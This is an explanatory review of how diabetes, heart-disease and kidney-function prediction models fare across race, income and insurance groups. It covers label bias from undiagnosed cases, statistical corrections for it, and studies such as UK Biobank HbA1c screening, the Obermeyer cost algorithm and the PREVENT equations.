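Tests of diabetes models by income, insurance, rural residence or type of clinic are much harder to find than tests by race, probably because medical records often contain race but not income. Education, income and occupation are typically missing, according to *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*. In *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes*, Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) examined 11 individual social measures in a nationwide US records database. Race, preferred language and marital status were mostly complete, as were neighbourhood measures. Researchers studying income therefore often have to use neighbourhood measures as a substitute.

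One of the most direct tests of a model in a poorer population was done in Chicago. The model estimates diabetes risk from an ordinary chest X-ray, partly using the fat visible in the chest. Its developers trained it on patients who were 75% White and lived in areas with a median social deprivation score of 18, on a scale where higher scores mean more deprivation. In *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026) applied it to 39,908 patients of a university hospital system that includes a community health centre. These patients were 53% Black and 23% Latino, with a median deprivation score of 80.

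| AUC | Original patients | Chicago hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes at the time of the X-ray | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| New diabetes within three years | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Deprivation may have contributed to the drop, but age and race changed at the same time. The new patients were about ten years younger on average. For existing diabetes, the AUC was 0.82 for White and Latino patients and 0.79 for Black patients. The researchers could not reliably compare richer and poorer patients, because most lived in highly deprived areas and the deprivation score described whole zip codes. They also suggest that some "new" cases were existing cases that nobody had diagnosed, which could explain part of the larger drop for new diabetes.

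*HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation* tested established risk scores in rural and urban Black South Africans. The American Diabetes Association's score ranked rural participants by risk more accurately than urban ones, and the African Diabetes Risk Score worked equally well in both groups. This suggests that living in a rural area does not in itself make diabetes harder to predict. But because the study tested risk scores rather than records-based models, and all participants had the same blood tests, it does not show how a model would perform on a rural clinic's records.

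Models for children's diseases have been less accurate for poorer patients in some cases but not in others. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes asthma models whose balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest socioeconomic quartile as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, which is one plausible reason for the difference in error. The childhood obesity models in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* performed slightly better for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

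Larger samples do not solve the problem if researchers report only overall results. The American Diabetes Association (2026) announced a records-based model covering 3,365,464 adults treated in the Kaiser Permanente Northern California health system. McNulty (2026) reported that the model had an AUC of 0.883 and predicted an average one-year risk of 1.03%, against an observed 1.01%. Overall results like these can look accurate even if the model greatly underestimates risk for a small group, such as patients with sparse records.

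## Recorded diagnoses, blood tests and hidden cases

Label bias can hide a model's errors even when researchers break results down by group. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on recorded diagnoses underestimates that group's risk, and the error doesn't show up in an audit against the same records. US survey data show this error for diabetes, and it is largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic adults. Researchers can detect it by testing everyone's blood, although the same HbA1c level may not mean quite the same thing in every group.

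### How an untested person becomes a healthy one

Medical records don't show which untested people have diabetes, so developers usually count everyone without a diagnosis or a positive test as a non-case. The table shows the effect of this choice in two invented groups of 10,000 adults. In both groups, 10% of adults have diabetes, but doctors test 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B. Within each group, they test people with and without diabetes at the same rate.

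| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases on record | 800 | 500 |
| Cases the records count as healthy | 200 | 500 |
| Average predicted risk | 8% | 5% |
| Expected-to-observed ratio, against the records | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected-to-observed ratio, against the true rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes among people without a diagnosis | 2.2% | 5.3% |

A model that takes group membership as an input, or has other inputs closely tied to it, will fit the recorded rates of 8% and 5%. An auditor who uses the same records will find a perfect match in both groups, even though the model underestimates risk by a fifth in Group A and by half in Group B. Hidden cases, shown in the last row, matter most for screening. They are more than twice as common in Group B, yet the model would rank Group A first for testing.

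Individual scores are distorted in the same way. A predicted risk of 6% corresponds to a true risk of 7.5% in Group A and 12% in Group B, so a clinic that tests everyone above 6% unintentionally requires people in Group B to be at higher risk before it tests them. This problem doesn't show up in each group's AUC, because the scores still rank people correctly within the group.

Dropping group membership from the model misleads the auditor in a different way. If no other input reveals the group, the average prediction is 6.5% for both groups, or 0.65 of the true rate in each. Compared with recorded diagnoses, however, the model seems to underestimate risk in Group A (a predicted-to-recorded ratio of 0.81) and overestimate it in Group B (1.30). Recalibrating each group to its own records would bring back average predictions of 8% for Group A and 5% for Group B, although both groups have the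 same true rate.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) make the general argument in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that when a label is biased, improving a model's agreement with it in each group, for instance by fitting a separate model per group, can introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters. The best-known example is an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. As a remedy, they analyse using a second label whose errors do not depend on group. If people with the same score have different rates of the second label in two groups, their true rates must differ too. Equal rates are weaker evidence that the true rates are equal, because a noisy label can hide a real difference.

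Predictions based on biased records can also keep the records biased. Suppose a clinic has 13,000 tests for these 20,000 people and divides them between the groups in proportion to predicted risk. Group A gets 8,000 and Group B gets 5,000, the same split as before, so the next set of records contains the same error.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups. It reserves "undertesting" for a difference between people at equal risk, since doctors may reasonably test a healthier group less. The paper used simulations to find when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately. Undertesting did not harm ranking when the groups had the same mix of characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and disease. When the mix differed, the AUC gap between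 groups grew as doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but it stayed at or below 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group. Diabetes in the US looks like the harmful case, because minority groups have higher rates of the disease and a larger share of their cases are undiagnosed. The simulations covered only ranking, so they do not rule out the calibration error in the table.

The same team compared testing across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients at a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and the basic metabolic panel, which measures glucose. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it shows unequal testing (disparate censorship) but not that Black patients had fewer tests than they needed.

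### Doctors' diagnoses and measured diabetes in US data

NHANES has both doctors' diagnoses and blood test results for the same people, so researchers can use it to check a biased label. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on 18,000 participants aged 18 to 70 from the 2011–2018 surveys. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, BMI and race or ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a fuller label, which counted anyone with a diagnosis or a blood test in the diabetes range as having diabetes.

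The model underestimated risk in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic adults. Including race as an input did not prevent this, because the model used it to reproduce each group's rate of diagnosis. A model trained on the fuller label with the same inputs matched the observed rates in all groups. The researchers think unequal access to doctors explains part of the gap.

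They plotted the errors and gave no ratios, but the size of the errors can be roughly estimated from the share of diabetes cases that the American College of Physicians reported as undiagnosed in each group for the same survey years. A model that exactly reproduced each group's diagnosis rate would have an expected-to-observed ratio of about 0.88 for White adults, 0.77 for Black adults and 0.72 for Asian adults. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a screening threshold of 1.5%. If the average undiagnosed shares also hold at low risks, an adult whom such a model placed exactly at that threshold would have a true risk of about 1.7% if White, 1.9% if Black and 2.1% if Asian.

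The comparison probably understates the problem for screening. Its fuller label includes people who already have a diagnosis, and those are the cases the model was trained to identify. Screening programmes look for undiagnosed cases, which were all labelled healthy in the training data.

Insurance produces a similar gap. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) starts from an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones. On NHANES data, models trained on diagnoses underestimated risk for both groups. Adding insurance status as an input worsened the underestimate for uninsured people, because they have fewer diagnoses and the model associated lack of insurance with lower risk.

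Their solution is a measurement model, which describes how a true case becomes a recorded one. Each person has a hidden severity score, which depends on the inputs as in a logistic regression, and a score above zero means diabetes. A person is diagnosed only if the score passes a higher threshold, which is raised further for uninsured people. A small random amount, different for each person, allows for factors such as reluctance to see a doctor. The software estimates the weights that best explain the recorded diagnoses, then calculates the probability that each person's score is above zero.

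Each bar shows how far the recorded rate of diabetes falls below the overall rate on the log-odds scale. The researchers took 14% as the overall rate, which is a log-odds of about −1.8. If 84% of insured cases have a diagnosis, the recorded rate is 11.8%, or about −2.0. If 71% of uninsured cases have one, it is 9.9%, or about −2.2. The paper puts the differences at 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people.

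With these bars, the predictions came close to those of a model trained on the true outcomes, for both insured and uninsured people. The mean squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.014 for the models trained on diagnoses. The share of people classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, because most people do not have diabetes and are easy to classify.

This was close to a best case. Diagnosis data cannot be used to work out how high the bars should be, so the researchers took them from a study of undiagnosed diabetes that used the same national survey over nearly the same years. A developer with worse information would get a worse correction. For example, one who assumed that 16% of cases were undiagnosed in both groups would still underestimate risk for uninsured people by about 15%.

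### A blood test for everyone in UK Biobank

UK Biobank took blood from its participants when they enrolled, between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the results with the participants' medical records. Among 174,920 people with an HbA1c result and suitable records from their family doctor, 6,663 had an HbA1c of 6.5% or more. The records of 1,245 of them (19%) contained no diabetes diagnosis and no diabetes drug.

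The researchers then trained models that differed in their labels but had identical inputs, drawn from demographic details and the year of records before enrolment. The enrolment blood tests were never an input. Two of the labels matter most here:

- The recorded label marked everyone who already had a diagnosis or treatment on record, and the model trained on all participants.
- The measured label marked everyone with an HbA1c of 6.5% or more at enrolment, and the model trained only on people with nothing on record.

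To compare the models, the researchers scored people who had no record of diabetes and whose data had not been used in training. They assumed that the 10% with the highest scores would get a blood test, and counted the cases this would find. Random testing would find 7.5 cases per 1,000 tests. Gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, found 20.5 when trained on blood test results and 15.2, about a quarter fewer, when trained on recorded diagnoses.

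Almost all of that gap came from non-White participants.

| Group and training label | Share of group tested | Cases among those tested | Share of group's cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, recorded | 9% | 1.3% | 18% |
| White, measured | 7% | 1.6% | 18% |
| Non-White, recorded | 26% | 3.2% | 32% |
| Non-White, measured | 74% | 3.1% | 89% |

Most of the rise from 32% to 89% in the share of cases identified comes from testing nearly three times as many people. Testing 26% of non-White participants at random would find about 26% of their cases, and testing 74% would find about 74%, so the number of tests alone accounts for 48 of the 57 percentage points. Neither model was much better than random selection at choosing individuals within the group. Among non-White participants without a diagnosis, 2.6% had an HbA1c in the diabetes range, and the rate was only slightly higher among those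 the models selected.

About 6,000 non-White participants had no record of diabetes, but this test found it in 157 of them. The recorded-label model would flag about 1,600 of the 6,000 for testing, which would find about 50 cases. The measured-label model would flag about 4,500, and testing them would find about 140.

Those extra tests still found about twice as many cases per test as the tests given to White participants, and the model found the same share of White participants' cases with fewer tests. The model mainly learned from the measured label that undiagnosed diabetes is much more common among non-White participants than among White participants. A rule that offered a test to every non-White participant would have done nearly as well in that group.

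The recorded label probably missed this because a diagnosis itself leads to more visits and prescriptions, so a model trained on diagnoses relies on signs of treatment that people with undiagnosed diabetes lack. Diagnosed and undiagnosed cases do look very different in the records. Among participants with an HbA1c in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had had an HbA1c test in the previous year already had a diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with 39% of those who had not. British doctors were not leaving non-White patients undiagnosed far more often, since 78% of non-White and 82% of White participants in the diabetes range had a record of diabetes.

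Using the measured label also raised the share of cases found in poorer areas, from 25% to 38% in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods. In the least deprived fifth, the share rose from 12% to 20%.

Health systems rarely have blood tests for everyone, but later diagnoses were a good substitute for diabetes. A model trained to predict who would be diagnosed in the next five years found 20.8 cases per 1,000 tests, as many as a model trained on blood test results. This worked because doctors recorded 81% of the hidden diabetes cases within five years. They recorded only 31% of hidden anaemia cases, so later diagnoses were a poor substitute for anaemia tests. In the United States, some people go without insurance or a regular doctor for years, and later diagnoses might miss too many of their hidden diabetes cases to be a good substitute.

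The results rest on only one blood sample per person. When researchers retested 23 participants who were still undiagnosed a few years later, only 10 were still in the diabetes range. But a stricter cut-off of 7% increased the measured label's advantage, which suggests that borderline results did not create it. UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier and less deprived than the British population, and the "non-White" category combines Asian, Black, Chinese, mixed and other participants, whose risks differ.

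### Correcting the label without testing everyone

A group can have a low rate of diagnosis because few of its members have diabetes or because few are tested, and diagnoses alone do not show which. Every statistical correction therefore needs either outside data or an assumption.

Jeong and colleagues tested a correction that needs blood tests for some people. Let g be the predicted chance that a person has a diagnosis on record, and c the chance that someone like them would have one if they had the disease. The chance that a person without a diagnosis has the disease is then

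g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g))

For the invented Group A, g is 0.08 and c is 0.8, so the formula gives 2.2%. For Group B, g is 0.05 and c is 0.5, so it gives 5.3%. These match the true rates in the last row of the first table, and Group B's rate is higher than Group A's even though its g is lower.

The correction worked less well on real data, where the researchers had to estimate c. With logistic regression, it raised the yield from 15.6 to 18.2 cases per 1,000 tests, but training directly on the blood tests gave 20.5. With gradient boosting, it made almost no difference for diabetes. When the researchers simulated having blood tests for only a random 10% of the training data, the correction found 16.4 cases per 1,000 tests and direct training found 16.8, little more than the uncorrected model. A small research sample may therefore be enough to show that a label is biased but too small to correct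 the bias.

#### Expectation-maximisation

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that uses only the clinic's own records, provided these show who had a test. It alternates between guessing the missing results and refitting the model:

1. Fit a disease model to the tested people alone, and fit a second model that predicts who gets a test from their characteristics and group.
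2. Keep the real result for each tested person. Give each untested person the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.2, instead of a zero.
3. Refit the disease model to these labels, with a penalty that lowers the estimates of untested people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The penalty counteracts unequal testing. For an untested person with a current estimate Q and a probability t of getting a test, the refit favours the risk p that minimises

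−Q log p − (1 − Q) log(1 − p) − Q log(1 − pt)

With Q at 0.2, the best p is about 0.17 for someone doctors would normally test (t = 0.9) and 0.197 for someone they would overlook (t = 0.1), so the overlooked person moves up in the ranking.

The method assumes that tests are always right, that every kind of person has some chance of being tested, and that a person's group affects testing but not disease once the model accounts for their other characteristics. The third assumption is doubtful for a model that uses only age and weight, because Black, Hispanic and Asian adults have more diabetes than White adults at the same age and BMI. The method also gets no information from people who never see a doctor, because their chance of being tested is close to zero.

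Chang and Wiens have not tested their method on diabetes. In one simulated setting, doctors tested a quarter of people and favoured the lower-risk group. The method's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for ordinary training, which counted untested people as healthy. Training only on the tested people did better, at 0.815, but it was less reliable when the researchers varied how disease depended on the inputs, and its worst AUC was 0.623, against 0.768 for the new method.

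The researchers also used real hospital data on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They took 5,301 Black and White patients, about 90% of whom had had the relevant test, and hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. The method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model given every result. Its accuracy gap between Black and White patients was larger than that of three of the eight alternatives, although one of those three was nearly useless overall. Both experiments measured how well the method ranked patients by risk, not calibration, so they do not show whether the predicted risks would be right for an undertested group.

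#### Hidden Markov models

Groups that doctors test too rarely tend to be diagnosed late, when the disease is advanced. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate how many cases the records miss. Its model assumes that each person moves through hidden stages (no disease, early disease, late disease) and that a test reveals the current stage. It uses the negative tests, the stage at diagnosis and the gaps between tests to estimate how often doctors test each group at each stage. It then calculates who would probably have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone at the rate of the best-monitored group. Developers add those diagnoses to the data and train an ordinary model on the corrected data.

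The method assumes that the disease never regresses, that tests are perfect, that early disease advances at the same speed in everyone, and that doctors find late disease equally quickly in all groups. The researchers simulated 50,000 people 200 times, with a fifth of them in a group that doctors tested half as often in the early stage. For that group, ordinary training gave an expected-to-observed ratio of about 0.75, and the correction raised it to 0.99.

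They then tested what happened when each assumption failed. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the corrected ratio was only 0.83. When the disease advanced faster in the undertested group, the correction overshot to about 1.11, because fast progression and late testing look the same in the data. Hidden cases at the start of the study had little effect on the correction.

On real data, the researchers predicted kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for it, so doctors were most likely to miss kidney disease in people without diabetes. In that group, the correction moved the ratio from 0.65 to 0.99. That result is nearly circular because the researchers scored the models against outcomes their own method had filled in. If the method had guessed too many hidden cases, the corrected model would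 have looked just as accurate. An independent check would require testing everyone's blood or urine.

A high HbA1c at diagnosis would be the natural sign that diabetes was diagnosed late. Diabetes fits the assumptions less well than kidney disease does, because HbA1c can fall again when people lose weight. Comparing groups would also require a given HbA1c to mean the same thing in each group.

### Whether HbA1c means the same in every group

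HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. It rises with average blood glucose, but it also depends on how long the red cells have been in circulation. If two people have the same average glucose, the one whose red cells live longer will have the higher HbA1c.

Black adults have a higher average HbA1c than White adults with similar glucose results. Ziemer and colleagues reported this in 2010 from two cross-sectional studies, and Mostafa and colleagues reported a similar difference in 2012 between South Asian and White European people. The gap is usually a few tenths of a percentage point. Jeong and colleagues cite both papers and accept that this difference may explain part of the high rate of hidden diabetes in their non-White participants.

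A difference of a few tenths of a point in HbA1c matters because so many people have values close to the 6.5% cut-off for diabetes. When Jeong and colleagues converted UK Biobank's results to the scale that family doctors' laboratories use, values near the cut-off rose by about 0.2 points, and the number of people with diabetes-range HbA1c and no diagnosis went up by half, from 1,245 to 1,890. If one group's HbA1c results were 0.2 points too high, correcting them would remove roughly a third of that group's hidden cases. Among non-White participants, the rate of hidden cases would fall from 2.6% to about 1.7%, which is still more than twice the 0.7% among White participants, so an offset of that size would explain some of the difference but not most of it.

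Sickle cell trait (carrying one copy of the sickle cell gene) and G6PD deficiency (a shortage of an enzyme that protects red cells) can lower HbA1c at a given glucose level. Both inherited conditions are more common in people of African descent. Some laboratory methods also misread unusual forms of haemoglobin. So although HbA1c can run slightly high for Black adults on average, it can be much too low for some individuals and hide their diabetes. A single correction for race would make the error worse for those people.

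Researchers disagree about what the average difference in HbA1c between Black and White adults means. Some argue that it is unrelated to glucose, so HbA1c overstates diabetes in Black adults, and a model trained on it will too. Data from continuous glucose monitors, which record levels day and night, partly support this view, because some difference in HbA1c remains between Black and White people with the same average glucose.

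The opposing view is that HbA1c can correctly reflect high glucose that fasting and two-hour tests miss. Those tests measure glucose at single moments, so a person can have normal results on both and still have high glucose after meals. Supporters of this view also argue that if HbA1c exaggerated glucose in Black adults, they would have less eye and kidney damage than White adults at the same HbA1c. Follow-up studies have not generally found that. On this view, raising the cut-off for Black adults would leave real disease untreated.

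The choice of blood test can also change how well a screening tool seems to work, as it did for the American Diabetes Association's rule in Black men and for the risk scores in the RODAM study of Ghanaians.

Fasting glucose does not depend on red cells, so it can serve as the second label that Mhasawade and colleagues recommend. It varies from day to day and misses people whose glucose rises only after meals, but a gap between groups that appears on both tests is unlikely to be caused by differences in haemoglobin. For example, in national US data, a larger share of cases is undiagnosed among Asian Americans and people without access to care, even when undiagnosed cases are counted only if both results are high.

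## Heart disease, kidney disease and care-management models

Researchers have tested some models for other chronic conditions by race more thoroughly than any diabetes score, and in three cases the findings led to changes. An algorithm used to select patients for extra care predicted their costs instead of their illnesses, so it missed many sick Black patients. Heart disease equations released without race in 2023 are more accurate overall than the earlier ones, but they still underestimate risk for some Black and low-income patients. The removal of race from kidney function estimates in 2021 shifted the errors between groups and gave some Black patients extra years of credit on the transplant waiting list. Diabetes models share most of these failures, but undiagnosed cases are a much larger problem in diabetes.

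### An algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

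The study used the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software based its scores on the previous year's insurance claims, not race. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the care-management programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

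At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c was about 0.6 points higher. HbA1c is a few tenths of a point higher in Black adults than in White adults with similar glucose, which may explain part of the HbA1c gap but would not explain the other differences.

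The disparity arose because the software predicted medical spending rather than illness. Its spending predictions were accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so at the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have missed this. Diabetes models trained on diagnoses have a related problem. Diagnoses do measure the disease of interest, but they miss people who have it and haven't been diagnosed.

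To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. Their retrained models give a more realistic estimate, and the table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

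| The model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share without adding race as an input. The new label is still imperfect because it depends on recorded diagnoses, so it misses undiagnosed conditions.

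Doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. This is a reason to be cautious about the Task Force's diabetes rule, which also relies on doctors to decide whether to test minority patients earlier.

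The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step towards a future version of the product. The result shows that the correction works on past data, but not that patients have since received more care. According to NIHCM, a health research foundation, the team also offered other developers free help with removing bias. Such software remains widespread. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an insurer that uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

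### The 2013 heart disease equations

US doctors use a patient's estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. From 2013 they calculated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, the developers used data on 20,338 White and 4,288 African American people, and fitted the equations separately by race and sex. Each weight can therefore differ between groups, whereas ARIC's race input only adds the same amount to every Black person's score. Hispanic and Asian patients were scored with the White equations. None of the equations included income or neighbourhood, so people in rich and poor areas with the same measurements received the same estimate.

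The separate equations were still poorly calibrated. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that, in a test on research cohorts, the equations overestimated risk by 22% for White women and 48% for Black men, with the other groups in between. Among members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health plan, the overestimates ranged from 68% for White women to 125% for Black men. Recalibration brought average predictions closer to observed rates in every group except White women.

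*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a study of patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, compared the equations with a model fitted to their data. The equations put 18.6% of White men and 13.6% of Black men above a treatment threshold when the fitted model put them below it. A large overestimate of risk for Black men therefore does not always lead to more unnecessary treatment for them than for White men. The effect of a calibration error depends on how many people in a group have risks near the threshold.

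The overestimates also varied by setting and were more than twice as large at Kaiser as in the research cohorts. A diabetes score tested in only one kind of population could likewise be less accurate in another.

### Equations without race

The American Heart Association published its replacement, the PREVENT equations, in 2023. They cover adults aged 30 to 79, add kidney function to the inputs and estimate the risk of heart failure as well as heart attack and stroke. They leave out race. Doctors can add a social deprivation index, which scores the patient's zip code. The development data covered 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*.

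PREVENT already affects the treatment of diabetes. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2026 US guideline uses a ten-year risk of 7.5% as the threshold for starting two newer classes of drug in some patients with type 2 diabetes. An underestimate of risk can therefore delay treatment.

PREVENT is better calibrated overall than the 2013 equations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported a calibration slope of 0.51 for the older equations in veterans, meaning that observed risk rose only about half as fast as predicted risk. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT also predicted deaths more accurately in a national sample.

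#### Results by race

The largest racial gap appeared among young adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) covered 161,202 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California aged 30 to 39. The expected-to-observed ratio was 0.54 for Black adults (confidence interval 0.48–0.65) and between 0.96 and 1.07 for the other groups. PREVENT therefore predicted roughly half of Black adults' actual risk. Over ten years, 1.4% of Black adults developed heart disease, compared with 0.6–0.7% of the others. These figures imply an average prediction of about 0.76% for Black adults, barely higher than for the other groups. PREVENT ranked people by risk about equally well in each group, with an AUC-type measure of 0.68 to 0.72.

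I.M. Matters' *PREVENT equations appear superior for predicting short-term CVD risk in young adults* (2025) reports another analysis of Kaiser members, which also found a ratio of 0.54 for Black adults. The two analyses probably share many patients, so the second adds little independent confirmation. In the second analysis, PREVENT was well calibrated in research cohorts, with a ratio of 1.10, while the 2013 equations predicted more than three times the observed risk.

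The gap was smaller among 2.5 million veterans. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, report that Mathew and colleagues' calibration slope was 1.09 overall and 1.29 for Black veterans. They interpret 1.29 as a persistent underestimate of risk, although Mathew and colleagues describe the slopes as similar across racial groups in their abstract. If observed risk were 1.29 times the prediction at every level, a Black veteran with a predicted risk of 6% would have a true risk of 7.7%, just above the 7.5% threshold, which could change the patient's treatment.

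Other populations showed no such pattern. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) studied 361,778 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and found slopes close to 1 in every racial and ethnic group. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* found that the equations generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and White adults. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) quotes researchers who also tested PREVENT in diverse populations and called for local evaluation and calibration of risk tools. A good result in one health system is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work well in another, and this is probably true of diabetes scores too.

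#### Results by income and insurance

The best evidence on income comes from *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 406,230 patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Only 127,151 had complete records. For the rest, the researchers filled in missing laboratory results and vital signs with the median for the patient's race and sex. PREVENT ranked patients about as well when the sample included these incomplete records, but it underestimated risk more.

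Harris, Bilker and Hennessy report that, in the study's subgroup results, predictions fell well below observed rates for Black patients, patients in the most deprived neighbourhoods, and those who had Medicaid or no insurance. Recalibration helped only modestly, and adding race and social factors changed little.

Replacing missing test results with the median may explain part of the error, because it makes a patient with an unmeasured problem look typical. If a man has an untested cholesterol level of 280 mg/dL, a model that fills in 190 will underestimate his risk. Uninsured people are more likely to go untested. Harris, Bilker and colleagues report that in US states that did not expand Medicaid, 72.6% of uninsured low-income adults had the recommended cholesterol checks, compared with 93.7% of insured ones. They propose a separate heart risk model that needs no laboratory results. Diabetes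 screening already has such tools, including the PRT, although they still depend on what a doctor has told the patient.

The deprivation index has not closed the gaps. In the Kaiser study of young adults, adding it improved neither accuracy nor fairness. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that the index lowered risk scores only for non-Black patients. This slightly narrowed the difference in statin eligibility that PREVENT had created, but Black patients' scores still fell the most overall. Like the neighbourhood scores in Ontario, an index based on zip codes can miss differences in individual income.

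The Kaiser results also leave out most young members. Of 1,066,388 people aged 20 to 39 with no history of heart disease, the researchers excluded 798,623, or 75%, because at least one measurement was missing or outside the range that PREVENT accepts. A doctor also could not use PREVENT to score people who had not had the necessary blood tests.

#### Possible causes

Harris, Bilker and Hennessy suggest that deaths from other causes explain some of the gap. PREVENT lowers a person's predicted heart risk to allow for the chance of dying of something else first, but it puts all other causes of death into one category. The model therefore assumes the mix of causes in its development data, where cancer was prominent. In groups where overdoses, suicides and injuries are more common, the adjustment could be wrong, and Harris and colleagues expect it to make predicted heart risk too low. Recalibrating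 the model changes its predictions but not the mix of causes it assumes.

Deaths from other causes cannot explain the results for young adults. If 2% of them died of other causes over ten years, at a steady rate, the number of heart events would fall by only about 1%, whereas PREVENT's predictions for Black adults in their thirties were 46% too low. The authors expect these deaths to have a small effect in younger patients, and nobody has yet tested the effect directly in older ones.

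PREVENT may also underestimate risk in disadvantaged groups because of missing outcomes. More than 90% of its development sample came from a commercial database of bills and medical records, which may undercount heart attacks and strokes in these groups. A model fitted to undercounted events predicts too few of them, just as diabetes models predict too few cases when diagnoses are missing from their training data.

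A simpler explanation is that PREVENT gives the same risk to people with the same measurements, even when one group's true rate is higher. Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025) notes a related concern that removing race from the model could cause it to underestimate risk for people whose exposure to racism raises it. The result for young Black adults fits this explanation, but PREVENT predicted risk accurately in Yan and colleagues' patients, so the size of the error varies with the population.

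### Kidney function estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. In research studies, Black Americans had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The 2009 version of the standard US equation therefore raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%.

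The adjustment mattered most for transplants. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR is 20 or lower. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but the adjustment would raise the estimate to 20.9, and the patient would have to wait until the disease got worse. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that this kind of delay could keep Black patients off the waiting list.

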